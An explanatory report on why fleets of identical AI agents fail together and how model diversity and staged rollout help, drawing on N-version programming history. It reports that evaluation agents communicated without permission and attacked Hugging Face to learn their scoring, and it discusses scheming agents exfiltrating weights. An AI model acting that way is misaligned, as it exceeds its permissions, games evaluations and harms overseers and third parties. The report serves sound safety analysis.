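# Reducing correlated failure in AI agent fleets through model diversity and staged rollout

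## Why a fleet of identical agents can fail all at once

Companies now give work to large numbers of AI agents, many of which are copies of one model. Copies share the same faults, so an input that misleads one can mislead the rest. A bad update can also reach all of them at once. Operators can limit the damage in two broad ways, by making the agents differ from one another and by updating them at different times.

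### Agents, weights and configuration

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as an AI that can make plans to achieve goals, carry out multi-step tasks with uncertain outcomes, and act on its surroundings, all with little or no human oversight. For example, an agent asked about an unpaid invoice might search the company's records, write to the customer and schedule a reminder, while a chatbot would only answer the question.

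Most such agents are built around a large language model, a neural network trained on vast quantities of text to predict the next word. The network consists of layers of connected nodes, and the strength of each connection is a number called its weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, explains that when the model makes a mistake during training, an algorithm adjusts these weights so that it performs better. The finished weights are stored in a file, which determines most of what the model can do and the mistakes it is prone to make. Anyone with the file and enough computer chips can run a thousand copies of the model.

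A model's weights can't do things like send an email without other software. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) lists the software that makes a model into an agent. Some of it turns the model's output into actions, some feeds back what happened (as a screenshot, say), and the rest supplies outside tools, a memory and often a routine of planning, acting and observing. An agent also has written instructions and sampling settings, which control how much chance enters the choice of each word. Together with the software, these form the agent's configuration, which is everything around the weights that shapes what the agent does. Two agents with the same weights can have different configurations, but an operator who wants five hundred agents for one job has every reason to write a single configuration and start it five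 hundred times.

An agent fleet is a large number of AI agents working at the same time, for one operator or across one economy. Operators have a financial reason to use similar agents. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, by the estimate in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, while running another copy of an existing model requires only computing power. Copies can also work better together than alone. *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together*, by the research group Epoch AI, lists better accuracy, more reliability and less waiting as benefits, and cites an internal research test at the developer Anthropic in which a team of agents beat a single one by 90.2%. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) judged it likely that a small number of similar models would power many of the world's agents. Reid and colleagues describe one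 shared base model as the status quo within a single organisation, since making agents differ takes resources and gives up the convenience of a standard.

### A thousand employees and a thousand copies

A bank with a thousand clerks expects mistakes every day, but it expects the clerks to make different ones. One clerk misreads a date, another is tired, a third never learned the rule about foreign cheques. Organisations rely on this variety whenever they ask for a second opinion. The Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* gives the examples of three engineers inspecting a bridge and two pilots in a cockpit. Human errors are not fully independent, since clerks who all learned from one faulty manual will repeat its fault. But if one clerk accepts a forged letter, there is still a fair chance that the next will question it.

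A letter that fools one copy of a model is likely to fool a thousand other copies for the same reason. The letter is a trigger, meaning an input, date, event or state that sets off a hidden fault. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a company runs five fraud-detection agents with separate duties, all variants of one base model. Criminals find a phrase that the base model consistently misclassifies. All five agents miss the fraud, and the system reports high confidence because they agree. The losses continue until human auditors spot the pattern.

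An agent fleet is a monoculture when it relies on one model, or on models so alike that they fail together. An error that would otherwise be limited to one agent then affects the whole fleet. Adding more copies, or having copies check each other's work, does not help because they all share the same flaw. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that when one kind of model writes, defends and tests software, a blind spot at one stage is likely to recur at the other two.

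Copies do not behave identically, though. Because of the random sampling, one model can respond differently to the same request twice, and small changes in wording can greatly alter its performance. Some of a fleet's mistakes are therefore scattered, much like the clerks'. If an instruction makes the model fail one time in a thousand, then on average one copy in a fleet of a thousand will fail. If a different instruction makes the model fail nineteen times in twenty, about 950 copies will fail together. In each case every copy has the same odds of failing, but only the 95% odds are disastrous for the fleet.

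A fleet can fail all at once even if none of its agents seeks power. Reid and colleagues wrote mainly about unreliability because they judged that most of the risk to organisations in 2025 came from agents that were not capable enough. More capable agents can also behave recklessly in pursuit of an ordinary goal. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, contrasts this with the older picture of an AI that secretly pursues one bad aim in every situation. In Anderson's view, bad behaviour that appears only in certain situations can also be dangerous, because the same situation can trigger it in many copies at once. If so, evidence that a model has no lasting hidden goal does not rule out a mass failure.

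One such failure occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone, through an evaluation of their hacking skills. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated without permission and that about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They seem to have acted mainly to learn how the evaluation was scoring them. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of one unreleased research model, and most or all of the others ran on a second OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Shared weights were only one of the links between the agents. They were also stuck on similar problems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks they discussed came from a set of 198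 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The agents also influenced one another, and OpenAI lists the adoption of goals from other agents among the causes. Of 533 agents already in contact some hours before the attack, more than 90% soon took part, partly from a general inclination to help their "peers".

Anderson distinguishes two ways many agents can turn bad together. A behaviour can spread from agent to agent, or something in a shared environment, such as a common code repository or a popular website, can trigger the same behaviour in each agent directly. Copies that never exchange a message can still fail on the same trigger, and a different model may help in that case. When agents persuade each other, a different model may be just as easy to persuade, so the operator also has to control which agents can communicate.

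### The average and the chance of failing together

Suppose a fleet has a thousand agents, each of which fails on one working day in a hundred. If the failures are independent, about ten agents fail on a typical day, and a day with more than thirty failures would occur less than once in ten million days. Now suppose the agents fail only when a shared trigger occurs, which happens on one day in a hundred and stops all of them. On average, the whole fleet is down one day in a hundred, and no agent fails on the other ninety-nine. Both fleets average ten failures a day, and testing any single agent would show the same 1% failure rate in either fleet.

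A fleet's average failure rate is different from the chance that many of its agents fail together. Failures are correlated when they occur together more often than they would if each agent failed independently. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) cites a measurement on a system of three agents that worked on network-intrusion and hospital-readmission data. Joint errors were 3.53 times as common as they would have been if the agents had erred independently, and 57.2% of errors came when the agents agreed. Those agents were conventional statistical classifiers of differing design, so the measurement does not carry over to copies of a language model. But it does suggest that multiplying individual failure rates together can underestimate the chance of joint failure.

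How much an operator should care about joint failure depends on how the harm adds up. If every failure costs $100, however many happen at once, the two fleets above lose the same amount in the long run, and an operator who can absorb a very bad day has no strong reason to prefer either. Often, though, the harm grows faster than the number of agents that fail together. A few employees can redo the work of ten agents by hand, but a thousand agents' work will have to wait. And if some of the agents were there to check the others, a joint failure also disables the checks meant to catch it.

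Similarity between agents can help or hurt, depending on whether their information is accurate. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) simulated financial markets for a single asset whose true value they controlled. Each market mixed copies of one language model with traders that bought and sold at random. When the copies had accurate information, the price followed the true value more closely as their share of the market rose. The experimenters then gave every copy, in every round, eight pieces of commentary claiming that the displayed fair value was 25–30% too high. The pricing error then grew with the copies' share, reaching five to seven times the baseline when they made up the whole market. Under neutral commentary, all of the models' orders had pushed the price in the right direction. Under the false commentary, the proportion fell to 68% for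 a Gemini model from Google, and to 54% and 42% for two of Anthropic's Claude models.

The set-up partly guaranteed this result, because the commentary told the agents to trade on the lower value. The experiment therefore measures obedience as well as judgement, and it had only three runs for each condition. All three models went wrong, so mixing them in one market would probably have given little protection against the same false commentary.

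Ross and colleagues also explain why adding agents does not by itself solve the problem. When many agents' actions are averaged, independent errors increasingly cancel out as the population grows, but correlated errors remain. In a separate trading test of seven models, they estimated that the variance left by correlated errors was about half the variance of a single model's behaviour, after removing each model's response to the gap between price and true value. More capable models also behaved more alike in that test. An upgrade could therefore lower the average failure rate while making agents more likely to fail together, and testing agents one at a time would reveal only the improvement.

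### Difference between agents and difference in time

Decorrelation is any deliberate step that makes agents less likely to fail at the same time or on the same task. It can leave the average failure rate unchanged or raise it. Suppose the operator of the thousand agents moves half of them to a second model that fails on two days in a hundred instead of one. Average failures rise from ten a day to fifteen, but a trigger that affects only one model now stops at most five hundred agents. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how many triggers affect both models.

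One way to reduce correlated failure is to make the agents differ from each other. An operator can mix models from different developers, or keep one model and vary its prompts, tools and settings. The Gradient Institute describes this as a design task that may require sacrificing some consistency or efficiency in individual agents. Reid and colleagues point out that models from separate developers often have similar architectures, overlapping training data and similar training methods, so a fleet with several suppliers can still be a monoculture with shared faults.

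The other group of measures staggers updates over time. A new model version can change how a whole system of agents behaves, so Reid and colleagues call for new tests whenever an agent receives a software update. If the operator updates the entire fleet at once, every agent gets any new fault at the same time. A staged rollout updates successively larger parts of the fleet, with a check before each step, so a fault that appears early can be contained to the few agents already updated. Staged rollout doesn't protect against an old flaw that every agent already has, so the operator also needs agents that differ. But a mixed fleet can still lose all the agents on one model to a single hasty update, which is a reason to use both measures together.

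## What mixing does to average failures and to total failures

Suppose an operator has a thousand agents and can run them all on one model or put two hundred on each of five models from different developers. Each model has a 5% chance of containing a flaw that makes every agent on that model fail. With a single model, the operator has a 5% chance of losing all thousand agents and a 95% chance of losing none. With five models, the risk depends on how often they share such a flaw, and the harm depends on how much worse it is to lose a thousand agents than two hundred.

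### Five models with unrelated flaws

If the flaws are independent, finding one in the first model doesn't change the probability that each of the other four is flawed, so the probabilities multiply. Two particular models are both flawed with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 1 in 400. All five are flawed with probability 0.05 to the fifth power, or about 3 in 10 million. Even if all five were flawed, the fleet might not stop all at once, because unrelated flaws would probably have different triggers.

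However, mixing raises the chance of some failure. Each model has a 95% chance of being sound, so the chance that all five are sound is 0.95^5, or about 77%, and the chance that at least one is flawed is about 23%. The chance of exactly one flawed model, in which case the operator loses two hundred agents, is 20.4%. The chance of exactly two is 2.1%, and of three or more about 0.1%.

Mixing models does not change the average loss. One model with a 5% chance of stopping a thousand agents gives an expected loss of fifty agents, and so do five models that each have a 5% chance of stopping two hundred. If the models fail independently, mixing replaces a 1-in-20 chance of losing the whole fleet with a nearly 1-in-4 chance of losing some of it, usually a fifth. An operator who counted only incidents, and not their size, would conclude that mixing had made the fleet less reliable.

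### Causes that reach every model at once

Real models do not fail independently, because their developers' training data and methods overlap. The common-cause share, c, is the part of a model's chance of failure that comes from causes that affect every model in the mix at once.

Take c = 0.3. Of each model's 5% chance of a serious flaw, 1.5 percentage points now come from shared causes and 3.5 from causes of its own. All five models fail if the shared cause occurs, or if it doesn't and all five happen to have flaws of their own:

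0.015 + 0.985 × 0.035⁵ ≈ 0.015

The second term is about 5 in 100 million, so the shared cause accounts for nearly all of the 1.5%. That risk is lower than 5% by a factor of 3.3, but it is 48,000 times the figure for independent flaws. In general, if each model has a probability p of a serious flaw, the chance of total failure cannot fall below c × p. Mixing can therefore divide the risk by at most 1/c, however many models the operator adds.

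| Models in the mix | All fail, c = 0 | All fail, c = 0.1 | All fail, c = 0.3 | At least one fails, c = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 0.70% | 1.62% | 8.3% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 0.51% | 1.50% | 11.5% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 0.50% | 1.50% | 17.6% |
| 10 | practically 0 | 0.50% | 1.50% | 31.0% |

With c = 0.3, the second model provides nearly all of the benefit. The third adds a little more, and the rest add partial failures without making total failure noticeably rarer. Reducing c from 0.3 to 0.1 cuts the chance of total failure to a third, which no number of extra models could do. An operator with two models should therefore focus more on what they have in common than on finding another.

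Safety engineers use the same calculation for backup pumps and valves and call the share beta. PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a guide from an engineering software maker, describes it as the most basic model of its kind. It assumes that a common cause makes every component in the group fail, and it leaves out the chance of several independent failures. The table shows that this omission hardly matters with three or more AI models. The all-or-nothing assumption matters more for AI. If three of the five developers bought the same faulty dataset, six hundred agents would fail together, and a single number c cannot represent that case.

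The value of c also depends on which models are in the mix. If a sixth model is immune to a cause of failure that affects the other five, c falls because that cause no longer affects every model. The limit of 1/c applies when the operator keeps adding models with the same weaknesses.

### Correlation and the effective number of agents

The common-cause share is hard to observe directly because total failures are rare. Researchers more often measure the correlation r between two agents' failures, which is 1 if the agents always fail together and 0 if their failures are unrelated.

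Suppose each of n agents fails with probability p, and every pair has correlation r. The variance of the share that fails measures how widely that share swings around its average. A single agent contributes p(1 − p), and there are n agents. Each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs contributes a further r × p(1 − p). Adding these up and dividing by n², to turn a count into a share, gives:

variance = p(1 − p)/n × [1 + (n − 1)r]

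If r is 0, the bracket equals 1 and the variance shrinks steadily as the fleet grows. If r is positive, the bracket grows too and cancels much of that reduction. The effective number, n / (1 + (n − 1)r), is the number of independent agents whose average would have the same variance. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/r but never exceeds it.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, worked through a case in which ten AI judges each picked the better of two responses. They made the judges from five models, using two prompt styles with each. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.206, so the bracket is 1 + 9 × 0.206 = 2.85, and the ten judges are worth about 3.5 independent ones. At the same correlation, a thousand judges would be worth only 4.8.

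Ignoring the correlation makes agreement look like stronger evidence than it is. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew panels of 100 comparisons and tested whether the judges preferred one set of responses. In 28% of the panels, a test that treated every vote as independent found a significant difference, but a test that allowed for shared errors did not.

The correlation can be higher, both among copies of one model and among models from different developers. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of a model were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) estimated that nine models from seven developers were worth 2.2 independent votes.

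The effective number can badly understate the risk of total failure if it is read as a count of backups. In the five-model fleet with c = 0.3, the correlation between any two models is about 0.29, which gives an effective number of 2.3. Two independent models would both fail 0.25% of the time, but the chance of losing all five models in this fleet is 1.5%, six times as high. The formula describes the ordinary spread of outcomes, and fleets with the same spread can have very different worst cases. Hossain and colleagues similarly report that when errors were concentrated in a subgroup of judges, the average correlation could fall even as majority decisions became less reliable.

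In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), Federal Reserve researchers Nagaraj and Lee simulated agents that sometimes cause losses and calculated the reserve needed to cover roughly 99% of outcomes. A single agent needed $2,245. In a fleet of 256 independent agents, low losses from some agents offset high losses from others, and the reserve fell to $153 per agent. When the 256 agents shared a model, it fell only to $782 per agent. The researchers chose the parameters for illustration, so the fivefold gap between the two fleets is an example rather than an estimate.

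Nagaraj and Lee also show that failures can be correlated even when agents share no model. In their analysis, each agent's losses depend partly on its own errors and partly on what the other agents do. If agents give their peers a weight of one half, average losses double. That alone does not make a large fleet unpredictable, because individual errors still average out. But if agents defer to each other more when conditions are bad, losses rise across the whole fleet at once, even if every agent uses a different model. Splitting the fleet into groups that do not influence each other would help, provided the groups do not all come under stress at the same time.

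Nobody has tested whether AI agents defer more under stress, and Nagaraj and Lee call it a conjecture. In an experiment they cite, language models followed their own private information 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for financial professionals. Instructions to maximise profit made the models somewhat more willing to follow the crowd, so operators may be able to cause or avoid the problem through the instructions they give agents.

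### How harm grows with the share that fails

None of this settles whether mixing is worthwhile, which depends on how the harm adds up.

Harm is proportional to the number of failed agents if each one does the same amount of harm, however many others fail. Agents that draft routine product descriptions come close to this, because each bad description needs one correction. In this case, mixing models doesn't change the expected harm and only makes it vary less.

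Harm is convex if it rises faster than the share of agents that fails. Suppose the operator of the thousand agents has enough staff to take over from 250. If one of five models fails, the staff can cover all 200 of its agents. If a single model runs the whole fleet and fails, the work of 750 agents goes undone. The expected number of uncovered agents is 37.5 with one model, 3.6 with five independent models, and about 13 with five models and c = 0.3. The average number of failed agents is practically the same in all three cases, but with mixing, most failures are small enough for the staff to handle.

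Insurers worry about the same pattern on a larger scale. According to Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits*, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss from a faulty agent at one company, but not a thousand losses at once from a failure further up the supply chain. The insurer Chubb has agreed to cover some AI incidents but excludes events that could cause widespread ones. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* describes a scenario, not a forecast, in which direct losses are about $100 billion and the wider costs could reach trillions if insurers pulled out and businesses cut back on AI.

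Harm is concave in the number of failing agents if a small failing minority causes most of it. Suppose every agent knows the password to a customer database, and flawed agents tend to reveal it. Because one leak is enough to expose the database, two hundred agents that reveal the password do almost as much damage as a thousand. The damage then depends mainly on whether at least one model is flawed, and mixing raises the chance of that from 5% to 23% if the flaws are independent. Deleting a shared archive or corrupting a database that every agent relies on would follow the same pattern.

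One fleet can face both kinds of harm. The harm is convex if customer-service agents stop answering, but concave if they leak customers' data. An operator therefore has to work out which failures would be worst before deciding whether to mix models.

### Nardo's harm function

*The Case for Mixed Deployment* (Nardo, 2025) describes all three cases with one formula, F(s) = s^η, where s is the share of agents that fail and the exponent η (eta) sets how steeply harm rises. Harm is convex when η is above 1, proportional when it equals 1 and concave when it is below 1. Nardo was writing about scheming agents, which secretly pursue their own aims while appearing to cooperate. The formula also applies to agents that are merely faulty, because it depends only on the share that go wrong. Nardo uses F(s) for the probability of a catastrophe, but it can also stand for harm as a fraction of the harm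 from total failure.

If half the agents fail, η = 2 gives a quarter of the maximum harm and η = 5 gives about 3%, while η = 0.5 gives 71%. Applied to the thousand agents, the formula gives these expected harms, as a percentage of the harm from total failure:

| Exponent η | One model | Five models, independent | Five models, c = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (strongly convex) | 5% | 0.04% | 1.5% |
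| 2 (convex) | 5% | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| 1 (proportional) | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.5 (concave) | 5% | 10.6% | 8.9% |

As η becomes very large, only total failure matters, and the expected harm approaches the chance that all five models fail. As η approaches zero, any failure is as bad as a total one, and the expected harm approaches the chance that at least one model fails. Mixing lowers the first chance and raises the second, but shared causes of failure weaken both effects because they make the five models behave more like one.

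The table assumes that all five models are equally good, which favors mixing. In practice, an operator who already uses the best model has to mix in worse ones. With η = 2 and independent flaws, five models are still better than one model with a 5% chance of a serious flaw, as long as each of the five has less than about a 15% chance. With c = 0.3, that threshold drops to about 10%. With proportional harm, any increase in the average chance of a serious flaw makes the mix worse than the single model.

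In Nardo's own example, an operator can choose among ten models, one of which it trusts more than the others. There is a 20% chance that all ten are bad and a 20% chance that none is. In the remaining 60% of cases, the trusted model is bad with probability 10%, and each of the other nine is bad with probability 20%, independently of the rest. Using only the trusted model gives a risk of 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 26%.

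With η = 5, the best choice is to run about 19% of the agents on the trusted model and divide the rest equally among the other nine. The risk falls to about 20%, nearly all of it from the case where every model is bad. For the trusted model, c is 0.20/0.26, or 0.77, so by the 1/c limit mixing can divide the risk by at most 1.3.

With η = 1, the operator should use only the trusted model, because only the average matters and the other models are worse. The 19% mix would raise the risk from 26% to 31%. The trusted model alone is also best when η is below 1. With η = 0.5, the same mix would raise the risk to about 43%.

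Nardo thinks convex harms dominate, mainly because a few honest agents could expose a scheming majority. This reason only partly applies to ordinary faults. Agents that still work can keep a service running, and their different answers may alert someone to the fault, but they can't take back a password a faulty agent has already revealed.

A commenter on the post questioned the convexity even for scheming agents. Suppose a model has an even chance of being bad, and a fleet made up entirely of bad agents has a 30% chance of copying the model's weights to an outside computer. Using that one model for everything then carries a 15% risk. A fleet in which half the agents are certain to be bad is safer only if its risk is below 15%. The commenter suspected that giving the bad agents half as many opportunities would barely reduce their chance of success. Even if every attempt were independent, halving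 the number of attempts would only reduce the risk from 30% to about 16%. The commenter still favoured mixed fleets, partly because an operator can stop using a model once evidence against it appears.

Nardo's later post, *Ensuring safety in mixed deployment* (2026), contains a model in which too much variety does harm even when the harm function is convex. A large set of models descends from one training process, which is bad with probability p. Each model then departs from that common origin with probability ε (epsilon). Departure rescues a model if the origin is bad and spoils it if the origin is good. If total failure means certain catastrophe, the risk is:

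p(1 − ε)^η + (1 − p)ε^η

With p = 5% and η = 2, the risk of total failure is lowest at ε = 5%, where it falls only from 5% to 4.75%. It returns to 5% at ε = 10% and keeps rising beyond that. The gain is small because the origin is usually good, so departures turn far more good models bad than bad models good. At ε = 5%, the average share of bad models nearly doubles, from 5% to 9.5%.

A steeper harm function justifies much more variety. With η = 5, the best ε is about 32%, and the risk falls to 1%. But on average about a third of the models are then bad, and the risk is low only because the formula assigns almost no harm to a one-third failure. If the operator has misjudged the exponent and harm is really proportional, the risk is 34%, nearly seven times the risk without any variety.

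## What earlier engineering learned from building different versions

The benefit of mixing models depends on how often they fail together. Software engineers faced the same question decades earlier about programs written by people. Engineers had long protected machines with spares, since two pumps rarely wear out at the same time. But a spare copy of a program contains every mistake in the original, so *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) calls using different code the natural defence.

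### N-version programming

In the late 1970s Algirdas Avizienis, a computer scientist at UCLA, and a colleague proposed N-version programming, in which several teams each write a program to the same specification without consulting each other. All the versions then run on the same input, and the system acts on the majority answer. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, describes rules that isolate the teams and control what they communicate, to keep their work as independent as possible.

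In theory, using different versions makes simultaneous failures much rarer. If three versions each fail on one input in a thousand, and their failures are independent, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a million.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) lists the savings that advocates expected. They thought each version could be less reliable and need less checking, and one suggestion was to buy programs by mail order from hobbyists. These savings depended on the versions failing independently, an assumption nobody had properly tested.

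John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California, Irvine, asked students at both universities to write part of a simplified anti-missile system. The program reads up to 100 radar points and checks fifteen geometric conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius. It then decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each run produces 241 yes-or-no results, and a version failed if it crashed or any result differed from that of a heavily tested reference program.

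Nine students at Virginia and eighteen at Irvine each wrote a version. They could use any reference book but could not discuss the project with each other. Each program then had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on one million random cases. Each case represented an unusual radar event, so they estimated that the run was equivalent to about twenty years of use.

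The programs were individually reliable. Six of the 27 never failed, the average was about 700 failures, and the worst program failed on 9,656 cases, just under 1% of the total. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases. Exactly two failed on 551 of those, and eight failed together on each of two others.

Some overlap would occur by chance, so Knight and Leveson calculated how much to expect. If p₁ to p₂₇ are the versions' individual failure rates and failures are independent, the chance that no version fails on a given case is:

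P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

A similar sum gives P₁, the chance that exactly one fails. The chance that two or more fail is 1 − P₀ − P₁. Over a million cases, this comes to 127 expected joint failures, with a standard deviation of about 11, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the software engineering blog The Shape of Code. The observed number, 1,255, was 100.51 standard deviations too high, and anything above 2.33 was enough to reject independence with 99% confidence.

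About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the task required. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, tested for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a line. Every shared fault in a preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so distance between the programmers did not prevent shared faults.

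The cosine mistake appeared in four programs but made two or more of them fail on the same case only eight times, while programs with seemingly unrelated faults often failed together. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, explains one way this can happen. Suppose a program gives a warning if any of ten conditions is true. A mistake in one condition has no visible effect when another condition has already triggered the warning. Two programs with mistakes in different conditions will therefore both look correct on most inputs and both be exposed on the few where no condition should be true. Bishop notes that the interceptor task is full of such logic and may be close to a worst case.

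Voting was still worthwhile. By Knight and Leveson's later figures, the average version failed about 700 times in a million, and the average majority vote of three versions failed about 40 times. If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, the vote would have failed about once in a million. Voting therefore reduced failures by a factor of roughly seventeen, rather than the several hundred expected with independent failures.

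### The dispute over the result

Avizienis and several of his former students objected that the experiment's programmers were students on a class project, that they had followed no rigorous development method, and that their programs were small and poorly tested. Avizienis conjectured that proper practice would have removed most of the faults, and the critics cited UCLA experiments in which identical faults were rare.

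Knight and Leveson answered these points in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The UCLA experiments had also used students. The 200 tests were only an entry check after the programmers' own testing, and the resulting programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. UCLA's program was longer, at 1,288 lines against an average of 554 for Knight and Leveson's, but still small by industry standards. Its specification was 64 pages long because it specified which algorithms to use, which left the programmers less room to differ.

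Their strongest point was that the UCLA researchers had counted identical faults but never tested whether failures coincided. A NASA-led group ran that test on twenty programs developed by a method close to UCLA's, and it also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. One of the critics was a member of the group.

The critics had stronger evidence for their argument that good practice reduces shared faults. Bishop reports that in the NASA experiment, the average trio failed four times less often than a single version. In a later flight-control experiment with a better specification and more thorough testing, the improvement was about thirteenfold. Bishop also found that the specification was often the main source of common faults. In one project, teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote a reactor protection program, and every fault found when the finished versions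 ran against each other came from gaps or ambiguities in the requirements. An operator who gives five different models the same ambiguous instructions risks the same kind of shared fault.

Knight and Leveson concluded only that independence did not hold for their program, and that nobody should therefore assume it when calculating the reliability of a critical system. They did not say that N-version programming was useless.

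### The experiment repeated with AI agents

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the original specification to AI agents (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They combined 23 models with five agent systems and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting 69 programs passed the entry check. On a million test cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. It appeared across languages and agents from different companies.

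Ron and colleagues then tried every possible group of three programs. The mean number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst trio only 419. But the trios that failed at all averaged 416 failures, so nearly all of them failed about as often as the worst one. Voting had removed the isolated errors but not the shared ones. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result on contest-style programming problems, where voting delivered less than half the gain that independent failures would allow.

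### Why separate work does not give separate failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that versions of a program can be expected to fail together even if the programmers who write them have no contact. Their explanation is that some inputs are harder than others.

Let θ(x), or theta, be the chance that a randomly written version fails on input x. On an easy input θ is close to 0, and on one that nearly everyone gets wrong it is close to 1. Two programmers working separately are like two random draws from all the programs that people might write. On a particular input x, the chance that both versions fail is therefore θ(x) × θ(x). Averaging over all the inputs that might arrive gives:

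P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

E means the average over inputs. The first term on the right is the product of the two failure rates, as if failures were independent. The second is the variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty differs from input to input. A variance cannot be negative, so on average two versions fail together at least as often as independence predicts, and exactly as often only if every input is equally hard.

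Suppose θ, the probability that a version fails on a given input, is 0.1 for 10% of inputs and 0 for the rest. Each version then fails on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of inputs. Multiplying the failure rates of two versions gives 0.0001, but the true joint rate is 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.001, ten times as high. The difference of 0.0009 is the variance of θ. If the first version fails, the input must be one of the hard ones, so the second version's chance of failing is 10% rather than 1%. Yet the correlation between the two versions' failures is only 0.09, which an operator might easily dismiss.

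In each row below, a single version fails on 1% of inputs, but the joint failure rate rises a hundredfold from the first row to the last:

| How difficulty is spread | Both of two versions fail |
|---|---|
| All inputs have θ = 0.01 | 0.01% |
| 10% of inputs have θ = 0.1, the rest 0 | 0.1% |
| 2% of inputs have θ = 0.5, the rest 0 | 0.5% |
| 1% of inputs have θ = 1, the rest 0 | 1% |

In the last row, a second version provides no benefit. Majority voting can increase failures on inputs that most versions get wrong. If θ = 0.6, a single version fails 60% of the time, a majority of three fails 65% of the time, and larger panels fail even more often. In a less extreme example, Eckhardt and Lee considered versions that fail on average twice in 10,000 inputs. They calculated that a system would need five such versions to fail less than once in a billion inputs if failures were independent, but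 seventeen with a plausible spread of difficulty across inputs.

The model describes the average pair of versions, and a particular pair may do much better or worse. Engineers can rarely use it to predict a real system's reliability, because estimating θ for even one input would take many separately written programs. It is useful because it shows that isolating teams from each other is not enough to make their versions fail independently. Developers of AI models who share no code or staff may still produce models that do poorly on the same tasks.

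### Making the methods differ

Littlewood and Miller (1989) asked what happens if the teams have to work in different ways, for example with different programming languages or different testing methods. What is hard under method A may then be easy under method B, so each method has its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B. The chance that one version of each kind fails on the same input is:

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

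Here a covariance replaces the variance. It is positive if the two methods tend to produce versions that fail on the same inputs, and negative if versions from one method tend to fail where versions from the other do well. When it is negative, two versions, one from each method, fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

In the example above, suppose each method has θ = 0.1 on 10% of inputs and 0 on the rest. If both methods find the same inputs hard, the joint failure rate is still 0.001. It drops to 0.0005 if they share half of their hard inputs, and to 0.0001, the rate for independent failures, if they share one-tenth. If they share none, the two versions never fail together.

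Forced diversity means requiring the teams to differ as well as keeping them apart. The theoretical case for it is that when two methods are equally good, a pair with one version from each is on average at least as reliable as a pair from a single method. This is because E[θ_A²] + E[θ_B²] − 2E[θ_Aθ_B] is the average of (θ_A − θ_B)², which cannot be negative. For a system of five versions that works as long as one version does, Littlewood and Miller found that spreading three methods as evenly as possible, as in AABBC, is better than building AAABC.

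The guarantee does not extend to majority voting among three versions, where mixing methods can reduce reliability. It also fails if one method is much weaker than the other. For example, if method B's versions fail at random on 20% of inputs, independently of A's, an A version and a B version fail together on 0.2% of inputs, twice as often as two A versions.

Negative covariance is also hard to find in practice. Littlewood and Miller calculated a positive correlation from Knight and Leveson's data and a negative one from a second experiment, which Littlewood and colleagues describe as rather contrived. Bishop gives a more natural, unplanned example from the reactor protection project. A faulty function in one program produced only false 1s, and its counterpart in another produced only false 0s, so the two could never be wrong at once. Engineers seldom know in advance which inputs a method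 will handle badly, so requiring teams to work differently does not guarantee different failures.

### Flight controls and reactor shutdown

Airbus adopted diverse software despite these doubts. On the A310, two different programs running on different microprocessors controlled the slats and flaps, the movable surfaces that give a wing extra lift at low speed. The system compared the programs' outputs continuously, and if they differed by more than a set amount, it disconnected itself after a short delay. The crew had backup procedures for flying and landing safely without it, so the system did not need to determine which program was right.

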